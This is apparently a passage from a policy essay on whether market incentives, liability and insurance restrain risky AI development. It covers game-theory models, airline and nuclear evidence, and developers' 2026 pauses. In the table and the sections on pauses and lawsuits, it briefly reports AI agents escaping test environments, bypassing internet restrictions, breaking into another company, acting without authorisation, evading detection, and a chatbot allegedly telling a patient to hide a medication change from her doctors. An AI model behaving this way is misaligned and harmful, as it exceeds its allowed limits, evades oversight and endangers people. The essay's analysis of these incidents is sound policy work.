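Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down, that the race has a single winner and that each team chooses only once. They also leave out customers. Their percentages therefore don't measure how dangerous the real race is. The model is more useful for identifying conditions that make a race worse. Several of these are present in AI, such as a close contest between several companies.

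### Newer models of slowing down without a law

A newer economic model lets each developer change its speed at any time instead of choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

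Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year, that a rival at full speed lowers it by 15%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 5% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, it grows by 2.5%. Racing therefore adds 2.5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, but each firm risks losing everything.

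If the yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research is below 2.5%, the firms won't keep to the safe pace. Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. The safety it gained would be worth more than the 10% growth it gave up. Between 2.5% and 10%, the firms may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. The pattern is the same as in the two-developer example, but here the firms hold back because they fear disaster rather than because customers reward them.

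The model partly supports the market argument because it shows that selfish firms can hold back without a law or a contract. But the firms count only their own lost profits. In this example, they would race at a 2% yearly risk of disaster, which adds up to about 18% over ten years. The risk of a disaster that killed many strangers but left both firms in business would not restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted losses to society.

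Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm that works on a model in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, the firms may be able to keep to the safe pace only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals was dangerous. In their model, teams choose their safety level once, so the leader uses the information to see how much safety it must give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms can respond to each other, so information helps them catch a rival that cheats. Developers release new models often enough to do this, which makes the newer result more relevant to them. That result also supports Zuckerberg's complaint about developers that keep their best models to themselves, although the remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest, an outside evaluator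 working inside the company, is closer to Amodei's.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power they may put into research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. This rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, so even selfish developers would prefer it to racing.

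The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and aren't forecasts. Gan also tried a 25% chance of catastrophe.

The developers in Gan's model race for two reasons: they compete for a prize that is more likely to go to whoever finishes first, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the competition before the second cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% in the 25% case. Removing it after the second cause closes less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the competition accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in the 25% case.

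Part of this result follows from how Gan built the model. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, so the contest must account for whatever the other forces don't explain. Customers also can't reward care in this model, because serving them does not affect a developer's final payoff, so *r* is effectively zero. Gan's results therefore cannot refute the claim that customers will pay enough for care to outweigh the prize.

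One developer's restraint seems to achieve little if the others don't share it. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also found that developers would slow to that pace on their own if they all published their research findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Real open releases fall well short of this because they come late and companies keep some of their research private.

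All these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race in which each player repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reused the game with language models as players, the unsafe choice always earned more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player would lose all their winnings at the end. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last.

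Fernández Domingos and Han found that players chose unsafe development more when they were falling behind. Their planned comparison of games with different levels of risk did not support the difference they expected. If companies behave similarly, a developer that is losing may take risks even when the danger is high enough that Fudenberg and Koh would expect it to hold back. But the risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, and volunteers in a short game may behave quite differently from a company's board.

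### Users who can check and users who can't

Other researchers have added users to models of the race using evolutionary game theory, in which people and companies copy whichever behaviour has been doing better. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled users deciding whether to adopt an AI system, developers deciding whether to make it safe, and regulators deciding whether to enforce the rules.

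In the basic version of the model, users can't tell which developers are safe, so a safe developer sells no more than an unsafe one, and its only reason to take care is the threat of punishment. In the paper's numerical examples, care lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 and punishment lowers it by 1.5. A developer therefore gains from taking care only if more than a third of its encounters involve both a user who adopts AI and a regulator who enforces the rules.

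But enforcement also costs money and brings these regulators nothing, so they stop enforcing, and developers then stop taking care. Everyone still uses unsafe AI if it is somewhat useful, but if it does users more harm than good, nobody uses AI, much as buyers abandon the market in Akerlof's example of used cars.

Alalawi and colleagues tried paying regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can help, but it can also lead to a cycle. When most developers are safe, regulators have few offenders to catch, so they stop looking and unsafe development returns.

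Results were better when users adopted AI only if its regulator had a good record. Regulators receive funding of 4 when people adopt AI, so this condition gives them a reason to enforce the rules. When enforcement costs regulators 0.5, developers become safe and users trust them. When it costs 5, which is more than the funding, the approach fails.

Discerning users therefore make a large difference in this model by judging regulators, but they never compare developers and can't choose between rival AI systems. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model also doesn't fully capture the race between companies. The model gives more support to the idea that careful users and regulation strengthen each other than to the idea that careful users can replace regulation.

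*Trust or Check?* (2026) comes closer to Zuckerberg's argument, because it assumes users can monitor developers themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. If checking is easy, developers have a reason to be trustworthy and users can learn how much to trust them. If checking is hard, developers can shift more and more risk onto their users. When an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, checking it is very hard for any single user.

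### When safety work makes agents more useful

Most of these models assume that care slows a developer down, which Zuckerberg and Huang would dispute. An agent that misunderstands its instructions is a poor product, so fixing it makes the developer both safer and more competitive. If all safety work were like this, developers would want to do it even in a race.

In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader similarly objected to Armstrong that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Askell and colleagues' argument partly allows for this, because it requires only that safety work add less speed than the same money would add elsewhere.

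The objection is largely right about following instructions. Suppose an agent does what its user intended in 80 tasks out of 100, and further training raises this to 95. Customers will pay more for it, and the developer's own researchers will get more done with it. A company would be foolish to skip that training to save time. If most of the danger came from agents that misunderstand what people want, Huang would have a good case that the choice between speed and safety is a false one.

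Better instruction-following also lets a developer hand over more of its research to the agent, which can speed up the race. This may be fine if the agent shares its user's aims. But the market rewards a developer for an agent that appears to share them, and METR worries that models that learn to avoid detection may only seem to.

Waiting is different, because a rival can use the time. Some of the testing a developer does during a delay will improve the product. But if it holds back a model that can find security flaws so that other companies can repair their software first, the delay may prevent a great deal of damage without making the model any better for customers.

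Competition rewards some kinds of security more than others. A developer wants to keep its models from being stolen, since a stolen model could end up with a competitor. It has less reason to pay for stronger barriers around agents that might attack other companies during a test, particularly if the barriers slow its researchers down.

Testing a model before the company's own staff use it delays the model's benefits to the company, even when the model is far from release. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. If the developer tests it for 30 days before letting researchers use it, it loses about six days' worth of progress. Testing also benefits the developer, because a faulty model could damage its own systems, but the developer gains much less from protecting outsiders such as Hugging Face.

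A developer that took only profitable precautions would therefore work hard on making its models follow instructions, but do too little waiting, containment and internal testing. The danger depends on where serious harm comes from. Someone who expects it mostly from misunderstood instructions can reasonably worry less about the race than someone who expects it from powerful models that no customer has used yet.

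### Airlines and nuclear plants under pressure

We can't learn from the models how real companies respond when safety competes with profit. Airlines and nuclear plants provide some evidence, though the two cases seem at first to conflict.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits in one year tended to have more accidents in the next. When an airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower. At early-1980s rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

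This estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain it. But Rose found a larger and more precise effect when comparing each airline with its own average over the years. That makes it unlikely that the link between profits and safety arose only because some airlines had managers who were better at both making money and preventing accidents.

Several explanations fit. An airline short of cash may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced staff. One close to bankruptcy has little to lose from an accident. It also has less future profit to protect, so in Klein and Leffler's theory a good reputation is worth less to it.

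The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the study, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents for the largest. One possible reason is that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, watched the largest airlines more closely and left them less freedom to cut back. The accident data are too limited to establish this difference, but reports of less serious incidents show it clearly. Among the smaller airlines, a margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents.

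Pressure to make a profit does not seem to have made American nuclear reactors less safe. After states reformed their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. She found that after the sales, the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity.

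Her summary for a wider audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), is a little more cautious. It concludes that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Hausman also warned that the reactors are ageing and that some may have longer-term profitability problems. If Rose's finding also applies to reactors, their safety would be most at risk when profitability suffers.

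The difference is probably due mainly to how much a safety lapse costs the owner. An earlier version of the study, Hausman (2011), reports the argument that companies would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses $960,000 in sales each day the reactor is idle, or almost $29 million if a safety problem closes it for a month. An owner that sells at market prices bears that loss directly, so careful maintenance protects its income as well as the public.

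An airline that postpones maintenance saves money immediately and will probably not have an accident that year. So the market rewards care much more reliably at a reactor than at a struggling airline. In terms of the two-developer example, the reward for care was large for the nuclear owners and small for the weaker airlines.

Regulators also help explain why the nuclear owners did not neglect safety. The reforms removed controls on electricity prices, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to supervise safety. Askell and colleagues point out that it can also impose serious penalties and monitor nuclear companies' inspections of each other. An owner that neglected safety would therefore have risked penalties long before it had a major accident.

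The airlines' experience is similar in this respect. In 1978 the government gave up most of its control over fares and routes but kept regulating safety, and Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. In both industries, companies came under more pressure to compete while a safety regulator limited how they could do so. Both are therefore evidence that competition and safety can go together under regulation, but they don't show what would have happened without a regulator.

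AI developers face weaker outside checks. According to Gan, the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. AI developers may also lose more from a delay. A reactor owner that shuts down for a month loses electricity sales but does not fall behind in a race to build the next reactor, while an AI developer that delays for a month may lose its lead as well as sales. The developers most likely to cut corners would then be those that are short of money or falling behind, and an agent from one of them could harm people who had chosen a more careful company.

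## Whether liability and insurance supply the missing incentive

The fifth premise of the market argument is that liability deters the harms that customers overlook. In principle it can, because a developer that has to pay for the harm its agents do to strangers will treat that harm like any other business cost. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability apply much less to harm to strangers.

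Liability can also remove the incentive to race. In the two-developer example, suppose customers don't reward care at all, but a developer that chooses speed expects to pay 2.5 in damages. If its rival is careful, a developer earns 1.5 from speed and 3 from care. If its rival is fast, it loses 0.5 from speed and breaks even from care. Care is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither developer has to trust the other. If expected damages are only 0.5, both will still race. Whether liability supplies the missing incentive therefore depends on how much a careless developer expects to pay.

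### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a developer pay for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was.

Strict liability and negligence can both get a developer to add a safeguard that costs $2 per user and prevents $5 of harm to strangers. A developer that leaves it out owes the $5 under strict liability because it pays for all harm, and under negligence because a court finds the omission careless. But the agent may still do $3 of harm per user that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Strict liability adds this $3 to the developer's costs and so to the price, and people stop using the agent for tasks that are worth less than the harm. Under negligence, strangers bear the $3, so the price doesn't include it and people use the agent too much.

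Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules by the incentives they create, leaving aside the cost of running the courts. That cost matters for AI, because in a negligence case the court must decide what reasonable care would have been. The victim may have to show that better training or containment would have prevented what the agent did, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets an injured person rely on how a product failed without identifying the fault that caused the failure.

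American developers are already subject to negligence law. As Lawfare explains, everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. OpenAI could therefore owe Hugging Face care even if Hugging Face was not its customer. The duty is broadest for physical injury and property damage and narrower for other harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Without such a change, shoppers who overpay because of a pricing agent would probably struggle to recover anything from its developer.

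Courts also look at what the rest of an industry does. If every developer skips a precaution, a judge may conclude that skipping it was reasonable. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns that one company's irresponsible practices could spread through competition, and the legal standard might then fall with industry practice. But Zuckerberg's statement that outside evaluation is already best practice could help someone sue a developer that went without it.

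Another objection is that developers should not have to pay for everything people do with a general-purpose tool. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical man who sells water from a spring that makes people intelligent, and is then held responsible for every use of human intelligence. It also describes a startup that builds a sales agent on a developer's model and sells it to another company. If the agent does harm, any of the three businesses might be at fault. This is a good argument against making the developer pay for all the harm, but it is much weaker when an agent attacks someone during the developer's own tests, since nobody else was using the agent.

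### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the danger, what each system costs to run, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, and whether its victims would sue. AI developers know more about their agents than any government does, which favours liability. But a developer might be unable to pay for all the harm its agents do, and victims might not sue, and both of these count against liability.

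Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. The expected harm is $300 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the danger for $200 million a year is worth having. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer will refuse it even if it is sure a court would hold it liable for all the harm.

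A worse potential disaster would not change the developer's decision. If the harm were $3 trillion, the expected harm would be $3 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss would still be $100 million. It would buy the safeguard only if it had more than $200 billion to lose.

Shareholders wiped out by a bankruptcy also lose the company's future profits, so liability restrains a rich and growing developer more than a failing one. The largest developers can pay for many kinds of harm. But Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specialising in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These estimates deserve some caution, because the insurers gain when people worry about such sums.

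### Victims who never sue

A developer can also avoid paying for harm because nobody sues, or because nobody can prove which agent caused it. A shopper who overpays by $3 won't hire a lawyer, and an attack on a hospital may leave no sign of which model the attacker used.

Suppose strangers recover damages for only a tenth of the harm that the $2 safeguard would prevent. Without the safeguard, the developer then expects to pay them $0.50 instead of $5. Informed customers will pay $1 more for the protection the safeguard gives them, so adding it is worth $1.50 to the developer. Because it costs $2, the developer leaves it out.

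Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, suggested using liability as fully as possible and then adding a tax to make up for the suits that nobody brings. In this example, the tax would be $4.50 per user on agents without the safeguard. But to set the tax, officials would have to estimate the harm in advance, while a court only has to add up harm that has happened. Nobody has a reliable estimate for rare disasters or untraceable leaks.

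Governments can sue when individuals don't, as American states did in their case against Meta.

### How long Meta's case took

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of misleading the public about the harm. Texas made a separate deal worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

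The states began investigating Meta in 2021, sued in 2023 and reached trial in August 2026. The settlement also ended state claims that Meta had shared users' data with outside companies, such as Cambridge Analytica, before the 2016 election (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*, 2026). Those claims took about ten years to resolve.

The payment was also small for Meta. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that only $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta made about $16 billion in profit in the previous quarter, so the guaranteed sum is roughly ten weeks' profit. Meta has ten years to pay it. If it pays in equal yearly instalments and the interest rate is 5%, the guaranteed part is worth about $9.3 billion today. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the amount was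 "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow." Fortune (2026) reports that the states had argued penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The threat of a larger penalty did change the products. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor with access to its staff and internal data. Liability can therefore force a large company to accept restrictions that its customers had not obtained. But this took five years from the start of the investigation, and a developer whose agents become much more capable every few months can do a great deal in that time.

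The settlement is also somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's remark three weeks later that Meta had not waited for rivals before delaying Muse. In the settlement, Meta asked for joint restraint when care was expensive and rivals could profit if it acted alone. About $5 billion of the settlement is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta will also cut the daily limit to one hour and block use from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, Meta wrote that "we cannot do it alone". Platformer compared Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma. A social network that limits teenagers' time may lose that time to another network, so Meta had an obvious interest in binding its rivals too.

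### The lawsuits against AI developers

AI developers may have to make their first large liability payments sooner than social media companies did. Section 230, a 1996 law, has largely protected websites from liability for what their users post, though Meta tried and failed to use it to stop the trial. According to a Moody's Analytics report cited in the Hindustan Times article, this protection may help AI companies less because their models help produce the content.

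Families have sued over several deaths. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and its partner Google settled two cases involving teenagers who had killed themselves. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, the terms are secret and neither company admitted liability. The secrecy makes it harder for other developers to estimate what such a case might cost them.

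OpenAI faces many more claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews 13 complaints that eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and suicide, and flattery that makes users dependent. Later in October, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued over her death. They allege that GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update of 2025, drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). No court has yet decided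 whether these allegations are true.

Nearly all these cases concern harm to a product's own users or their families. The main exception comes from the states, which also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. If Iowa wins on that count, developers will have a legal reason to take more care before release, when customers have the least influence. The states' main claim, deception, gives a weaker incentive because a developer can reduce its risk of being sued by promising less instead of taking more care.

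Amodei considered the economic damage to Hugging Face minimal, so a suit over it would probably recover little. The attack revealed a fault that could cause enormous harm, but ordinary damages pay only for harm that has occurred.

### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages after near misses, to make up for disasters too large for them to pay for. In the $300 billion example, the developer ignores $200 billion of the possible harm, or an expected $200 million a year. Suppose the same fault also has a 2% chance each year of causing a minor incident that does $1 million of damage. If a court added $10 billion to the damages after such an incident, the developer's expected loss would rise by 2% of $10 billion, which is the missing $200 million. It would then expect to lose $300 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard.

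This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If the minor incident had the same one-in-1,000 chance as the disaster, the court would have to add $200 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. The court must also know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it guesses one in 10,000 when the true chance is one in 1,000, it will add only $1 billion and the developer will again refuse the safeguard. An award 10,000 times larger than the damage would also be hard to defend on appeal.

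The most worrying objection to near-miss damages is that a developer which expects a $10 billion bill for a nearly harmless incident has a strong reason to hide it. Courts could not punish hidden incidents, and other developers could not learn from them. Near-miss damages would probably need a duty to report incidents and outsiders who could check compliance.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could solve the same problem earlier. If the law made the developer insure against the full $300 billion, an insurer able to pay that sum would charge at least $300 million a year without the safeguard and very little with it, so the developer would save money by adopting the safeguard.

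Nobody sells $300 billion of cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, so the developer would need 6,000 such policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required $300 billion of cover would in effect ban the model, while requiring only $50 million would hardly affect a developer that already stands to lose $100 billion.

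Insurers are wary of covering AI agents partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and set aside $100 million. If all the businesses use one model and its errors hit them all at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average payout is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but it says they cannot price a failure that sets off thousands of claims at once.

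Many ordinary policies still cover AI losses because insurers did not think to exclude them. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. The law firm Jones Day, in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), warns that this cover may disappear at the next renewal. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose such exclusions.

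Insurance exclusions hurt victims when the business that harmed them can't pay, but they don't necessarily make businesses less careful. A hospital that has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself has more reason to choose a safe agent than a hospital whose insurer pays without asking questions.

Insurance improves safety most when the insurer checks the agents it covers. Armilla, an insurer that specialises in AI, tests models for weaknesses before it agrees to cover them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an evaluator working for a fee, because it loses money if it approves a dangerous agent. Its tests can still miss rare failures and agents that detect they are being tested. Armilla also avoids covering anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health, which excludes much of the harm that OpenAI's users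 and their families are suing over.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the White House accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability. That risk might make executives act on warnings, but it might also make them prefer not to receive any in writing.

### Pooled insurance for nuclear power

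A nuclear accident could also cost more than any one operator could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. The act caps the industry's total liability.

Suppose five AI developers, each with $100 billion to lose, had a similar pool with no cap. If one caused the $300 billion disaster, it would pay $100 billion and the other four would pay $50 billion each. Each of the four would expect to lose $50 million a year because of a rival's carelessness. Together, the five would expect to lose $300 million a year, so they would gain by insisting on the $200 million safeguard.

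Developers who share liability in a pool could insist that a careless member take more care only if they could inspect it and make it comply. A pool therefore gives developers a financial reason to restrain each other, but it still needs the kind of coordination that Zuckerberg hoped to avoid. The law would also have to require the pool, since a careful developer would not volunteer to pay for a careless one.

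A cap on liability weakens the incentive. If it limited the total payment to $150 billion, the five developers together would expect to lose only $150 million a year and would no longer want the safeguard. Some in the industry have asked the American government to guarantee AI liabilities. Unless the government charged developers for the guarantee according to the danger, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

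### Liability together with regulation

Amodei wants to keep the liability that Zuckerberg relies on, but he doesn't think it is enough by itself. He set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he wrote that a developer that follows the new rules should still have to pay if it fails to take reasonable care. He wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone."

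Economic theory supports him on this. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally best. A regulator lacks information, so some of its rules will be too strict and others too weak. Under liability alone, a company that might escape a suit or be unable to pay will take too little care. With both, a rule can require the $200 million safeguard that the developer would otherwise refuse, and liability can still give the developer a reason to fix a fault that only its engineers know about.

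Amodei wants to apportion responsibility according to fault, so strangers would still bear the harm that a developer causes despite taking reasonable care. This protects developers from paying for everything their customers do, but it gives them no reason to run a dangerous model less often once they have taken the required precautions.

Zuckerberg's argument also depends on the law staying roughly as it is. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has argued for a federal moratorium to prevent a patchwork of state liability rules, partly because he doubts judges and state governments have the technical expertise to enforce them consistently. LawAI replied that liability is the most suitable tool for many of AI's risks. If Congress shielded developers from liability suits, it would remove one of the two pressures Zuckerberg relies on.

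## What developers did on their own in 2026

If the market argument is right, developers will hold back dangerous work without waiting for rivals or a new law. Several developers held something back in 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | When and for how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | Access was still limited in June | The model's skill at exploiting security flaws |
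| Meta | Release of its Muse agent | "Several months", reported in September | Safety and security |
| OpenAI | Training of its newest models | Two weeks in the summer, and again from late September | Agents that got out of their test or training environments |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September, shortly before its planned October release | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
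| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | Preventing recursive self-improvement |

The table leaves out delays that the American government imposed. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

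### Why each developer held back

Zuckerberg offered Meta's delay as his own example. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as writing that it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". He added that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that distinguish agents. A developer that believes this will delay an untrustworthy agent to protect its own sales, as the market argument predicts. But companies often release software late for ordinary reasons, and outsiders can't tell how many months of the delay Meta spent on safety. Meta also had to deal with an incident in which Muse broke into another company during a security test, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists under 5 August.

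The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for Zuckerberg's position. OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour before release, and the company said it had to weigh that behaviour against the model's capability. Customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions, so market incentives should discourage this kind of fault.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI more because of its timing. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz later judged to be clearly the best model available (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI gave up a chance to respond, but the loss may have been small, since Mowshowitz was already expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra.

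OpenAI paused training after things had gone wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, it imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused work on its most capable models again because an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Altman said on a podcast, according to Axios, that developers may have to pace themselves so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. A pause after a failure can prevent another failure, but the developer has already exposed other people to the danger.

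Anthropic's limited release of Mythos did more for people outside its customer base. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that in June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. These organisations could look for flaws in critical systems before attackers had an equally good tool. Many of the people this protects have never used Claude, so we would not have expected it from the first premise of the market argument. But Anthropic also warned that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos and release them without similar safeguards. One developer's restraint could therefore give organisations time to make repairs, but only until a less careful rival caught up.

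### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest case of a developer slowing down as a precaution.

Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to safety and security projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved and more than 100 others were following. At the end of September, 100 people were about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Some of this work protects Anthropic's own property, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could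 run the model without paying for it.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that he also wrote of "costly delays", but it gave no figure for the cost.

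The six-week delay is less impressive when compared with Anthropic's own pace. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks and then resumed at that rate, Anthropic would still advance about 77% further in a year than at its earlier pace. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay and made up for part of it.

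The 14-day wait also slows Anthropic very little at present. It prevents the company from using a newly trained model for research into making models more capable, but allows safety and security work. If the new model would make capability research 20% faster, Anthropic loses less than three days of progress by waiting. If a future model made that research five times faster, it would lose 56 days of progress at the old pace. The wait would then delay research most when self-improving AI was closest, and a company that accepts it now might abandon it.

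### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set public goals that Anthropic grades itself against.

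Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. Its last private funding round before its IPO valued it at $965 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A pause would therefore put far more money at risk than it would have in 2023. This fits the fear that developers will keep a safety promise only while it costs them little, but it does not prove that money was the reason for the change.

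Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed its next model. But a promise also helps rivals predict what a developer will do. In the two-developer race, a developer that will be careful only if its rival is careful needs some assurance that the rival will be, and a goal the rival can revise gives less assurance than a commitment to stop.

In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Anthropic's 2023 promise required a pause whenever safeguards fell behind, even if the company expected to catch up. Under the new statement, it would stop only after losing confidence in its whole project. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expected to discover in time that Anthropic could not build AI safely.

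### Releases while others held back

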